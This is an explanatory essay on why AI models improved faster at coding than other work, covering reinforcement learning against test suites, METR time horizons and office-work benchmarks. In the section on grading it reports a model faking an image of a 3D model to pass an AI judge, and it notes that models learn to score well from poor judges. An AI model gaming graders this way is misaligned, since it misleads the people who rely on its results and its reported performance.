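# Why AI leads in coding, and what that implies for forecasting and negotiation tools

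## How models are trained and four explanations for their skill at coding

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that write text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by a calculation over billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Over the past few years, they have improved at writing software faster than at most other skilled work. Coding's lead is the amount by which AI progress on software tasks exceeds progress on other skilled work.

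People who follow the field usually give four explanations for AI's skill at coding: computers can check programs easily, public code is plentiful, coding earns AI companies money, and the companies' own engineers use their models to write code every day. How soon we should expect models to become good at other things, such as forecasting (putting probabilities on future events) and negotiation, depends partly on which of these factors matter most. Each factor comes into play at a particular stage of a model's development, so it helps to know how developers build one.

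### How developers make a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers collect a very large body of text, split it into tokens (short words or fragments of words) and have the model guess each token from those before it. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given the correct tokens higher probabilities. A model that predicts the closing lines of a program well has learned something about what programs do, so prediction alone produces a good deal of usable skill. The model at this stage, before reinforcement learning, is called a base model.

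The large developers now publish outlines of this material for the European Union. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for its current flagship model, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest band on the form, and lists source code alongside web pages, reference works and technical documentation. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports the same band and mentions datasets from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Neither company says what share of the total is code.

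Until about the start of 2025, two fairly short stages followed. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards then became a standard further stage.

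Reinforcement learning (RL) has a model make many attempts at a task and adjusts it towards those that score well. In the newer stage, the score comes from a verifier (whatever checks the attempt), which here is an automatic one such as a test suite or an answer key. Developers package each task with its verifier as an RL environment, which the model can reset and retry.

A training task might consist of a copy of a software project with a known bug and a set of tests that fail until the bug is fixed. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a fix and 4 pass. A common kind of algorithm scores each attempt 1 for passing or 0 for failing, then subtracts the group's average, here 4/16 or 0.25. Each passing attempt therefore gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The algorithm then makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely,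 in proportion to the weights. This doesn't require an example of a correct fix. But if all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so the base model must already succeed sometimes.

Karpathy gives two reasons why this stage grew so quickly. First, people do not know which intermediate steps suit a language model best, so they could not have written good examples, whereas RL lets the model find steps that work. Second, he considers automatic rewards hard to game, which allows much longer training than human ratings do, though this holds only to the extent that the tests are good. The gains per dollar were high enough that developers spent on RL much of the computing power they had meant for pretraining. The models of 2025 were about the same size as their predecessors but had far longer RL runs.

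The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2025) dates the change to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 and says nearly every other major laboratory followed. Making the change could be cheap at first. Sebastian Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* cites an estimate of $294,000, excluding salaries and earlier experiments, for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek to turn its base model into the reasoning model R1.

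The finished model can answer questions in a chat window or work as an agent. Karpathy describes an agent as a model that strings together reasoning and tool use in a loop, and he calls Anthropic's Claude Code the first convincing example. Given a bug, a coding agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Coding therefore benefits from easy checks both in training, when tests score the model, and in use, when they guide its next attempt.

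### The four explanations

Easy verification improves coding skill through the RL stage. Checking whether an attempt at a task succeeded is easy when a machine can do it quickly, reliably and many times over. A test suite meets this description, unlike a human reader grading a business plan. Karpathy names three conditions that a task must meet for this kind of practice, and Jason Wei names five. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) stresses that code is a formal language whose failures show up often and close to their source, so a statistical model can generate attempts and a strict check can accept or reject them. By this argument, fields with no independent verifier cannot divide the work this way.

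The same pattern appears within software work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, finds that systems are strong where there is a test to run or a crash to reproduce. There is less evidence on whether generated documentation is accurate or whether a restructured program still behaves as it did before, and mistakes there tend to go unnoticed. The review concludes that performance depends mainly on whether someone can check the result, and less on the difficulty of the task. It also cautions that benchmarks cover the checkable part of the work, so their scores overstate how well the systems do on the rest. Some of the contrast between the two kinds of work may therefore come from how performance is measured.

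Abundant public code helps earlier, in pretraining. Programmers have put an enormous amount of their code online, along with manuals, bug reports and discussions of how to fix problems. A model trained on all this starts RL with a fair chance of solving ordinary programming tasks, so it has successful attempts to learn from. Code is also more regular than prose. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that models generally predict code with less error than prose, but that reducing the error further takes much more additional data for code, which makes a large supply more useful.

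*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on Form, a specialised language for long algebraic calculations. A model with 756 billion parameters, given 6,000 characters of documentation, scored more than 20 percentage points below a model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on 4,633 verified examples. The paper attributes the result to the absence of Form from the larger model's pretraining. Because the smaller model's training examples had also passed a check, the result supports the explanations based on data and verification together. The experiment included no proprietary models.

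The demand explanation is that laboratories put more compute and effort into the skills customers pay for. They choose which training environments to build and which data to buy, and a company that earns its money from programmers will tend to favour programming. OpenAI reports using its own and outside models to generate extra training examples where specialised data is scarce, including for coding. It also reports working with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work, so companies can develop other skills in the same way if they think them worth the expense. If this explanation is right, a skill that is as easy to check as coding but that nobody pays for would lag behind.

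Own use means that AI developers use their models to code in their daily work. An engineer whose model botches a change to the company's code sees the failure at once, understands it, and may work near someone who can fix the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited this closeness to the people who build AI as a reason that programming changes first. The work also leaves records that developers can train on, and Anthropic states that it may use data from its employees' use of internal-only model versions. A model that codes well speeds up the building of its successor too, but that would help every skill. It would widen coding's lead only if engineers used the time they saved to improve the models' coding.

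Own use is easy to confuse with demand, because both direct effort towards programming. Their effects differ when customers want help with something the engineers never use models for, such as negotiating a lease. Of the two, only demand would direct effort towards that skill.

### Karpathy's change of mind

Few people who know the field well rely on just one of these explanations. Karpathy, for example, at first offered one almost exclusively, then added another within half a year.

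His November 2025 note, *Verifiability*, starts from an analogy with the computers of the 1980s. He argues that to predict which jobs those computers would change, one would have asked whether a person could write down the exact rules of the work, as with typing or bookkeeping. Neural networks are trained against an objective instead of following written rules, so the "most predictive feature" of a task becomes whether a machine can verify the result. Models improve quickly at checkable tasks such as mathematics and code, and may surpass the best human experts. For creative and strategic work, and work that depends on context and common sense, they have to rely on imitating human examples or on skill carrying over from other training. The note doesn't mention revenue or the preferences of laboratories.

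On 20 April 2026 Karpathy spoke at AI Ascent, a gathering of founders and researchers in San Francisco (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). He was still trying to explain why models are so uneven. The same model could restructure a program of 100,000 lines, yet when he asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car, it could advise him to walk. He now added a second part to his explanation, attributing the unevenness to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care" (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). He says laboratories build more training environments for skills that are worth more in the economy, such as coding, and have probably left out many checkable tasks because the skill would not be useful enough.

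Ten days later, in a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) wrote that he had earlier traced the unevenness to verifiability and was now extending that explanation to include economics, because revenue and market size determine what laboratories put into RL. He said he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

The November and April accounts differ on tasks that are easy to check but that nobody pays for. Under the November account, models should improve at such tasks because they can practise them, while under the April account they stay behind until a laboratory takes an interest. Karpathy said on stage that there are valuable tasks that laboratories neglect, but he declined to name one, so his talk contains no test of the April revision.

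His main example was chess. Models improved a great deal at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he recalls reading that OpenAI had put a large amount of chess data into pretraining. If so, a laboratory can sharply improve one skill through its choice of data. The example is weaker evidence about the role of money, since few customers were probably paying for chess. It also concerns pretraining, where the public-code explanation applies too.

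Karpathy complained that the code models write often works but is bloated and brittle, and that they fail badly when he asks them to simplify it. He thought this was probably because RL doesn't reward good style. He saw no fundamental obstacle and said the laboratories "just haven't done it yet". Customers pay for good style, public examples of it are plentiful, and engineers at AI companies look at code all day. Style lags despite these advantages, which supports the verification explanation, although his guess that laboratories could build a suitable reward if they tried is evidence against it.

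*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which Karpathy says an AI model produced from his talk and earlier writing, describes a model's spikes in capability as roughly the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Multiplication is a reasonable guess at the form. It implies that each factor does more when the others are present, and that if one is near zero, the others achieve little. But in Karpathy's own post, economic value works by attracting training attention, so the formula counts one influence twice. It also leaves out own use.

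### Why the answer matters

If AI leads in coding mainly because code is easy to verify, skills that are hard to check will stay behind however much anyone spends on them, because there is no reliable score to train against. Negotiation is an obvious example, since people can disagree for years about whether a deal was good. Forecasts can be scored clearly, but only after the event. If the main reason is demand or laboratories' own use of coding tools, other skills lag because they are lower priorities, and a laboratory that decided to focus on negotiation could improve it fairly soon. If public code matters most, progress elsewhere depends on whether comparable records of the work exist or whether someone will pay to create them.

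The alternative explanations are less opposed than this makes them look, because effort can make work easier to verify. Asked which work would resist automation, Karpathy answered that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggested a council of AI judges for writing. A laboratory can also pay experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria by which a human or a model grades work that has no automatic test. How well this works depends largely on the quality of the judges and rubrics, since a model will learn to get high scores from a poor judge as readily as from a good one.

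AI already appears to be improving outside programming. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the largest gains over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, in agentic coding, computer use and long-horizon knowledge work. That kind of knowledge work is harder to score by machine than a bug fix, so the gain there doesn't fit well with a strict version of the verification account. The gain could come from data and rubrics that the company paid for. It could also be spillover, where training on one skill improves another. An agent that has learned to stay on track through a long programming task may also do so when writing a long report.

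## How far coding is ahead and how much of the gain other skills share

Measuring how far coding is ahead requires a scale that also applies to other work. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The scale expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep working, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

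### Software progress in human time

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with results that a program can score. METR times paid professionals on each task, usually over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

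METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α reflects the model's ability. The log-odds of success (the left-hand side) fall by β each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero. The average β is about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that β, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

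GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. The uncertainty about any one model is large. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The suite also has few long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

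The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a refined version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart therefore probably exaggerated software progress in roughly 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through that range. The exaggeration matters little over the whole period, because when Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimated ability without converting it to time, the points almost coincided with METR's.

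### Mathematics and computer use

In its 2025 comparison, METR applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. Many of these had only an overall score for each model, so METR assumed that difficulty rose with task length as steeply as in its own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Software tasks, programming contests, mathematics contests and graduate-level science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. The horizon on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, doubled about every three months, slightly faster than on METR's software tasks, so coding had no clear lead over contest mathematics even then.

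Computer use here means operating a desktop or website as a person does. Its horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Poor tooling may explain some of the gap, since one computer-use benchmark's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Driving improved much more slowly, with Tesla's system taking about 20 months per doubling.

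Mathematics has kept up with coding since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI ran or chose the comparison itself, and scores this close to the maximum can no longer show which model is better. Still, with a score this high, mathematics is hardly trailing coding. Because mathematical answers, like code, are easy to check, mathematics will be useful later for separating the explanations for coding's lead.

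### Office and professional work

Most paid work has no set of correct answers to grade against. Three benchmarks are meant to cover this kind of work, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compares them.

| Benchmark | Work covered | Average human time | Who grades | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts comparing AI and human work | 74% |
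| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI model with a rubric | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI) | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual and audio work | 29 hours | Experts comparing AI and human work | 4% |

The three scores differ so much partly because the tasks differ. GDPval gives the model exactly what it needs. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones, and its developers deliberately made the tasks harder for models. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require 3D models, animations and music, which current systems handle worse than text. The 74% on GDPval means that experts preferred the AI's work in 60% of cases and judged it equal in another 14%.

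Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen the most since then. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in less than a year. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Better models account for only some of the gain. Agents had one hour per project in the first round and now have up to 24, along with more professional applications and a second agent that criticises each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

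How long a Remote Labor Index project takes a person predicts little about whether a model can do it. Success rates were flat or slightly higher for the projects that had taken people longest. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's scale depends on models succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer. Because that pattern holds in software but not in freelance work generally, no single time horizon can describe a model across both.

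The broadest evidence comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, had 41 models answer them, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. A response passed if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. Models passed 60% of the time overall. The rate was 55.6% for computer and mathematical occupations, 56.0% for management, 63.9% for office support and 49.8% for law.

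On these figures computing is slightly below average, but its tasks were also longer, averaging 20.2 hours against 3.2 for office support. The paper estimates how quickly success in each field falls as tasks get longer. By that estimate, AI would succeed on about 61% of 3.2-hour computing tasks, which removes most of the gap with office support. At 10.1 hours, the average for legal tasks, it would succeed on about 58% of computing tasks, about eight points more than in law. These conversions are rough because task lengths vary widely around each average.

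The study's design also removes much of a coding agent's advantage, because models had to answer a single prompt in at most 700 words, without opening files or running anything. Programmers may be stricter judges than office staff, and the newest models in the sample date from 2025, before much of the recent progress in agents. The study does show that models have no special advantage in computing work when they write a short answer and a person judges it. Newer models improved by similar amounts in almost every field.

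### The part of the gain that skills share

Models tend to get better at many things at once. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates how much of the difference between models a single number can capture. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The analysis included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it filled in missing scores using the five most similar cases.

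One component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for a code-editing test, 0.28 for a mock mathematics contest and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software projects. Models that were good at programming were usually also good at science and mathematics.

Only one other component stood out from random noise, and only barely. Models scored higher on it for doing well at simulated office jobs and computer use, and lower for doing well at video questions and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the title. None of the component's largest weights belongs to a standard programming benchmark. If coding ability had varied independently of other skills, the analysis would probably have found a component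 made up largely of programming tests, but it did not. However, the analysis only covers models up to late 2025, and an average across many developers could miss a specialism that developed later.

The shared half probably overstates how much one skill helps another. In a separate analysis of pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the models span many years, because a new model beats a much older one at almost everything. This would happen even if developers had improved each skill independently.

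Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and raising it raises everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs its own training, but customers want many skills and developers pay to train them all. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Claude's scores, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' spending on specialised training environments stronger evidence, though developers might buy these environments and still get substantial gains in other skills.

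Scores from finished models can't show how much of the coding gain other skills share, because developers train each model on many skills together. A direct test would train some copies of one base model with reinforcement learning on code alone, then compare all the copies on law, writing and mathematics. Comparing successive releases, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, is a much weaker substitute. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that Astra tied for first place on its index of coding agents but scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, the older model, on its version of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point gap means that the judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time.

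Astra's excellent coding evidently did not carry over to all office work. But it took only 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5, so it may have stopped too early on tasks it could do. It also beat its predecessor on two other tests of office skills, scoring 69% to 60% on business workflows and 31% to 27% on reasoning over professional documents. The case better illustrates how loosely the skills are linked than any limit on how far gains in coding can spread.

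### How grading affects the comparison

Benchmark builders like tasks that a program can grade, because human graders are slow and expensive. Laboratories like the same tasks for training. METR points out that anything a machine can grade can become an RL environment, so a benchmark author who wants automatic grading without overstating the models' abilities has to design more realistic tasks than the laboratories do. METR also says that it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. Researchers can introduce a similar bias by writing benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Programming has a great many tasks that suit both benchmarks and training, so its scores are probably the most inflated.

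METR has some direct evidence that measured coding ability is inflated. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. A maintainer, the person responsible for a project's code, may reject a fix that passes the tests. METR's human timings also inflate the results, because the people it hires start without knowing the project. Someone who already worked on it would finish sooner, which would shorten the model's measured horizon.

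AI judges can cause the opposite error by inflating progress outside coding. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it agreed with people about older models, which passed 3.3% of the time. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a pass rate of 18.8%, while people gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. It mostly ranked the models correctly but badly overstated how much they had improved. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D file. AI-judged scores on office work could therefore make coding's lead look too small. The risk is lower for APEX-Agents, where the judge checks specific facts, a use that Brand and Burnham consider reasonable.

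Results from working programmers are less impressive than benchmark results. The review *Vibe Coding* describes three findings that seem to conflict. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks per week in field experiments but took 19% longer in randomised trials, and company records showed a 441% rise in time spent reviewing code. The review attributes much of the conflict to differences in what researchers measured. Counts of finished tasks rise with volume but leave out the time colleagues spend reading the extra code. *Vibe Coding* conjectures that the gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on large, older projects, but it identifies no study designed to test this.

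Maintainers of public projects face the reviewing problem directly. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used program curl, ended its bug bounty after six years because poor AI-written reports were taking up too much time. He also says that skilled people using AI tools have found deep flaws that earlier tools missed. The Rust project banned code that contributors had generated with AI without understanding it.

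These findings lower estimates of how useful AI coding is, but they are weaker evidence against its lead, because none of them compares programmers with lawyers or accountants, who also have to check what a model gives them. If checking takes up a similar share of the gain in every profession, the benefits shrink in all of them and coding stays as far ahead as before. The lead would shrink only if benchmark scores overstated real usefulness more in software than elsewhere. METR's holistic grading suggests that they might, since experts already judge the whole result on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

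### The size of the lead

Rates of progress are fairer to compare than scores. The best models in the Mertens study passed 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and 70% in the third quarter of 2025, which raised the odds of success from 1.5 to about 2.3, a factor of 1.6. Over the same 15 months, METR's software horizon, doubling every four months, would have doubled nearly four times. With a slope (β) of 0.6, this multiplies the odds of completing a software task of fixed length by about 9.5. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's data and got about half that value, which would reduce the factor to 3.4.

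By this calculation, the odds of success grew two to six times as much in software as in general text-based work. The lower end is the safer guess because people who rate open-ended work disagree with each other, which hides some of the improvement.

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of the gap between coding and freelance work. Remote Labor Index projects take a person 29 hours on average. A model with a 16-hour horizon, the longest METR can measure reliably, would complete about 37% of software tasks of that length, while Fable 5 completes about 16% of the Index's projects. Some of the difference comes from the Index's stricter grading, since it is harder to satisfy a client than to pass a test.

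Coding's lead over other skills ranges from nothing to about two years. It has no lead over mathematics or graduate-level science questions, and little or none over short written answers in management, finance and office support. Law is modestly behind. Computer use was about two years behind in early 2025, and the Center for AI Safety still counts operating professional software among the things agents do worst. No estimate is possible for nursing or managing people, which METR notes are among the most common well-paid jobs in the United States, because the benchmarks cover too few of the central skills.

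## How cheap checking turns into skill at coding

If the verification explanation is right, coding should have no clear lead over mathematics or science questions with answer keys, since a machine can check those in moments too. A single step of reinforcement learning shows why quick checks matter so much.

### One training step

SWE-bench, the parent set of SWE-bench Verified, takes its bugs from public Python projects, and researchers have used it to test and train models. In one task, a function in the algebra library SymPy that solves xⁿ = a (mod p) leaves out the answer 0 when a is divisible by p. The model receives the bug report and the project's files from before the repair, and has to fix the code.

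*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the benchmark scores a model's attempt to repair faulty code. The model never sees the tests. Some tests fail on the faulty code and should pass after a correct repair. Others already pass and must keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test.

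Training on such a task works the same way. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The model worked as an agent until it submitted its change, and the tests then returned 1 or 0. DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a set of 8,000 bug-fixing tasks with unit tests and a training recipe that samples 16 attempts at each task. The update that follows uses a formula called the policy gradient:

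∇J(θ) ≈ (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(oᵢ | q)

Here q is the task, G is the number of attempts, and oᵢ is the i-th attempt. The term π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, produces that attempt. J is the model's average score, Aᵢ is the attempt's weight, and ∇ is the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Each attempt becomes more or less likely in proportion to its weight.

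In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 attempts passed, the weights were 0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. DeepSeek then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns these into about 1.7 and −0.6. As a result, a pass gets a much larger weight when few attempts pass than when most do. DeepSeek also limits how far a single update can move the probability of an attempt, and penalises the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself.

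The verdict of the test suite enters the formula only as a number. Anything that returns a score can therefore act as the verifier.

The method is wasteful, though. An attempt's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every token in a passing attempt gets the same weight, whether it belongs to the decisive line or to an unnecessary step. Useful steps stand out only because they appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and that difference becomes clear only after many checked attempts.

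The need for a mix of passes and failures also limits how hard the tasks can be. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will be mixed 56% of the time. At 1% this falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to under 2%. *ExecCritic* (2026) ran into this problem when training a model to write tests. When RL started from the base model, every attempt in many groups scored zero, and the reward stayed low and erratic. The reward rose steadily when the model was first trained to imitate good examples.

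### The price of a million verdicts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its model that went straight from pretraining to RL, for 10,400 steps. At 32 questions a step and 16 attempts a question, that is about 5.3 million scored attempts. The table gives an illustrative price for one million verdicts, using round hourly rates and times chosen for the example.

| | Test suite | Paid expert |
|---|---|---|
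| Assumed effort per verdict | 2 minutes on a machine rented at $0.20 an hour | 30 minutes at $100 an hour |
| Cost per verdict | two-thirds of a cent | $50 |
| Cost of a million verdicts | about $6,700 | $50 million |
| Time for a million verdicts | 33 hours on 1,000 machines | 12 working weeks for 1,000 experts |

Experts cost 7,500 times as much as the tests in this example. If the tests cost ten times as much as assumed and the experts a tenth as much, the experts would still cost 75 times as much.

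The attempts cost money too. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports spending over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts at office and coding tasks with two leading models, or roughly $4 each. At that rate, a million attempts would cost about $4 million. Checking them with tests would add less than 1% to the bill, while having experts check them would make it more than ten times larger.

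A test suite still takes human effort to build, but only once, and it can then grade any number of attempts. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that this kind of preparation can make a task much easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest. Competitive programming websites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek made its own. It had a model write candidate tests, discarded those that known-correct programs failed, and then picked the ones that caught known-faulty programs.

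Some coding tasks take longer to check than others, and this affected DeepSeek's results. Contest problems are quick to grade, but running a real project's tests takes a long time. DeepSeek therefore did little RL on software engineering, and it reports that R1 was not hugely better there than V3, its ordinary chat model.

### Wei's and Karpathy's conditions

Wei, an AI researcher, proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions. Karpathy's three conditions overlap with Wei's but add the ability to start the task over.

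| Condition | What it requires | Does coding meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth (Wei) | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Mostly, for whether a bug is gone; much less for whether the code is well designed |
| Speed (Wei) | A check takes seconds | Yes for contest problems; often not for large projects |
| Scale (Wei) | Many checks can run at once | Yes |
| Low noise (Wei) | The check closely tracks real quality | Partly, because many test suites are faulty |
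| Continuous reward (Wei) | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Usually not, because an attempt passes or fails |
| Resettable (Karpathy) | A new attempt can start afresh | Yes, by restoring the original files |
| Efficient (Karpathy) | Many attempts are possible | Yes, though less so for long projects |
| Rewardable (Karpathy) | An automatic process can score any attempt | Yes, wherever good tests exist |

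Coding meets the conditions that let models practice with few resources better than it meets those that make practice accurate. It lacks a continuous reward, but this matters less than it may seem because, as Wei notes, one can average pass-or-fail results over many examples. A training group of 16 does much the same thing.

Wei supports his law by pointing out that nearly all past benchmarks were easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also says, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. Hard-to-check skills are therefore mostly missing from the record, so it doesn't show how much more slowly they improved. His argument from the mechanics of training is better. Fast and accurate verdicts allow many updates, each carrying a lot of information.

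### The same model before and after

Researchers can isolate the effect of RL by training one model further against automatic checks and measuring it before and after. OpenAI came close to this in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI resumed o1's RL with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The model's rating on Codeforces, a competition site with chess-style ratings, rose from 1673 to 1807. By the usual rating formula, the new version would beat the old one about 68% of the time. The original o1 had also improved on GPT-4o's rating of 808, but those two models may have differed in more than their RL.

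Checking programs at the time of use helped even more than the extra training. Discarding programs that failed the sample tests published with each problem raised the rating from 1807 to 2092, and a fuller strategy for choosing among many candidates raised it to 2214. o3, which was trained with far more RL, then reached 2724 without a hand-built strategy. On problems where checking was hard, it often wrote a slow, simple program alongside its fast one and compared their outputs.

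DeepSeek reported results for several skills. The largest gain was in R1-Zero, whose score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL alone. DeepSeek then built R1 in stages, beginning with a short round of imitation and then a first stage of RL. The table shows the model before that RL, after it, and at the end of all training.

| Test | Before first RL stage | After first RL stage | Finished R1 |
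|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 39.6% | 44.6% | 49.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 77.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

The first RL stage helped mathematics and contest programming a good deal, bug fixing modestly, and general requests hardly at all. The verification explanation predicts this pattern, which also suggests that spillover to open-ended work was small in early 2025. But scores on the two tests of general requests improved enormously in the later stages, when DeepSeek added ordinary writing and conversation data and a reward model (a model trained to predict which answer a judge would prefer), so the lag wasn't permanent, at least on these tests. An AI judge grades both tests, and DeepSeek's reward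 model had learned from an AI judge's preferences, so the gain may partly reflect a better fit to such judges.

OpenAI had found a similar split with human raters. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), people compared anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. The gains in science were also uneven. On graduate-level questions, o1 scored 92.8% to GPT-4o's 59.5% in physics, but only 69.2% to 61.6% in biology. All these questions have answer keys, so ease of checking can't explain the difference between the subjects. Perhaps long reasoning helps more with calculation than with recall.

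More recent experiments make RL look less powerful by itself. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained one of NVIDIA's smaller models and tested it on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The base model earned 21.7% of the points with a single attempt at each problem. RL alone raised this to 24.9%. Training the base model instead to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised it to 46.7%, and adding RL after that raised it only to 48.5%.

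Easy checking may still be important despite this result, because the RL run was short and the stronger model had probably acquired much of its own skill through RL. Once one model has learned by practice, others can copy it without repeating most of the practice. The result suggests that a skill without good automatic checks could improve quickly if excellent worked examples were available.

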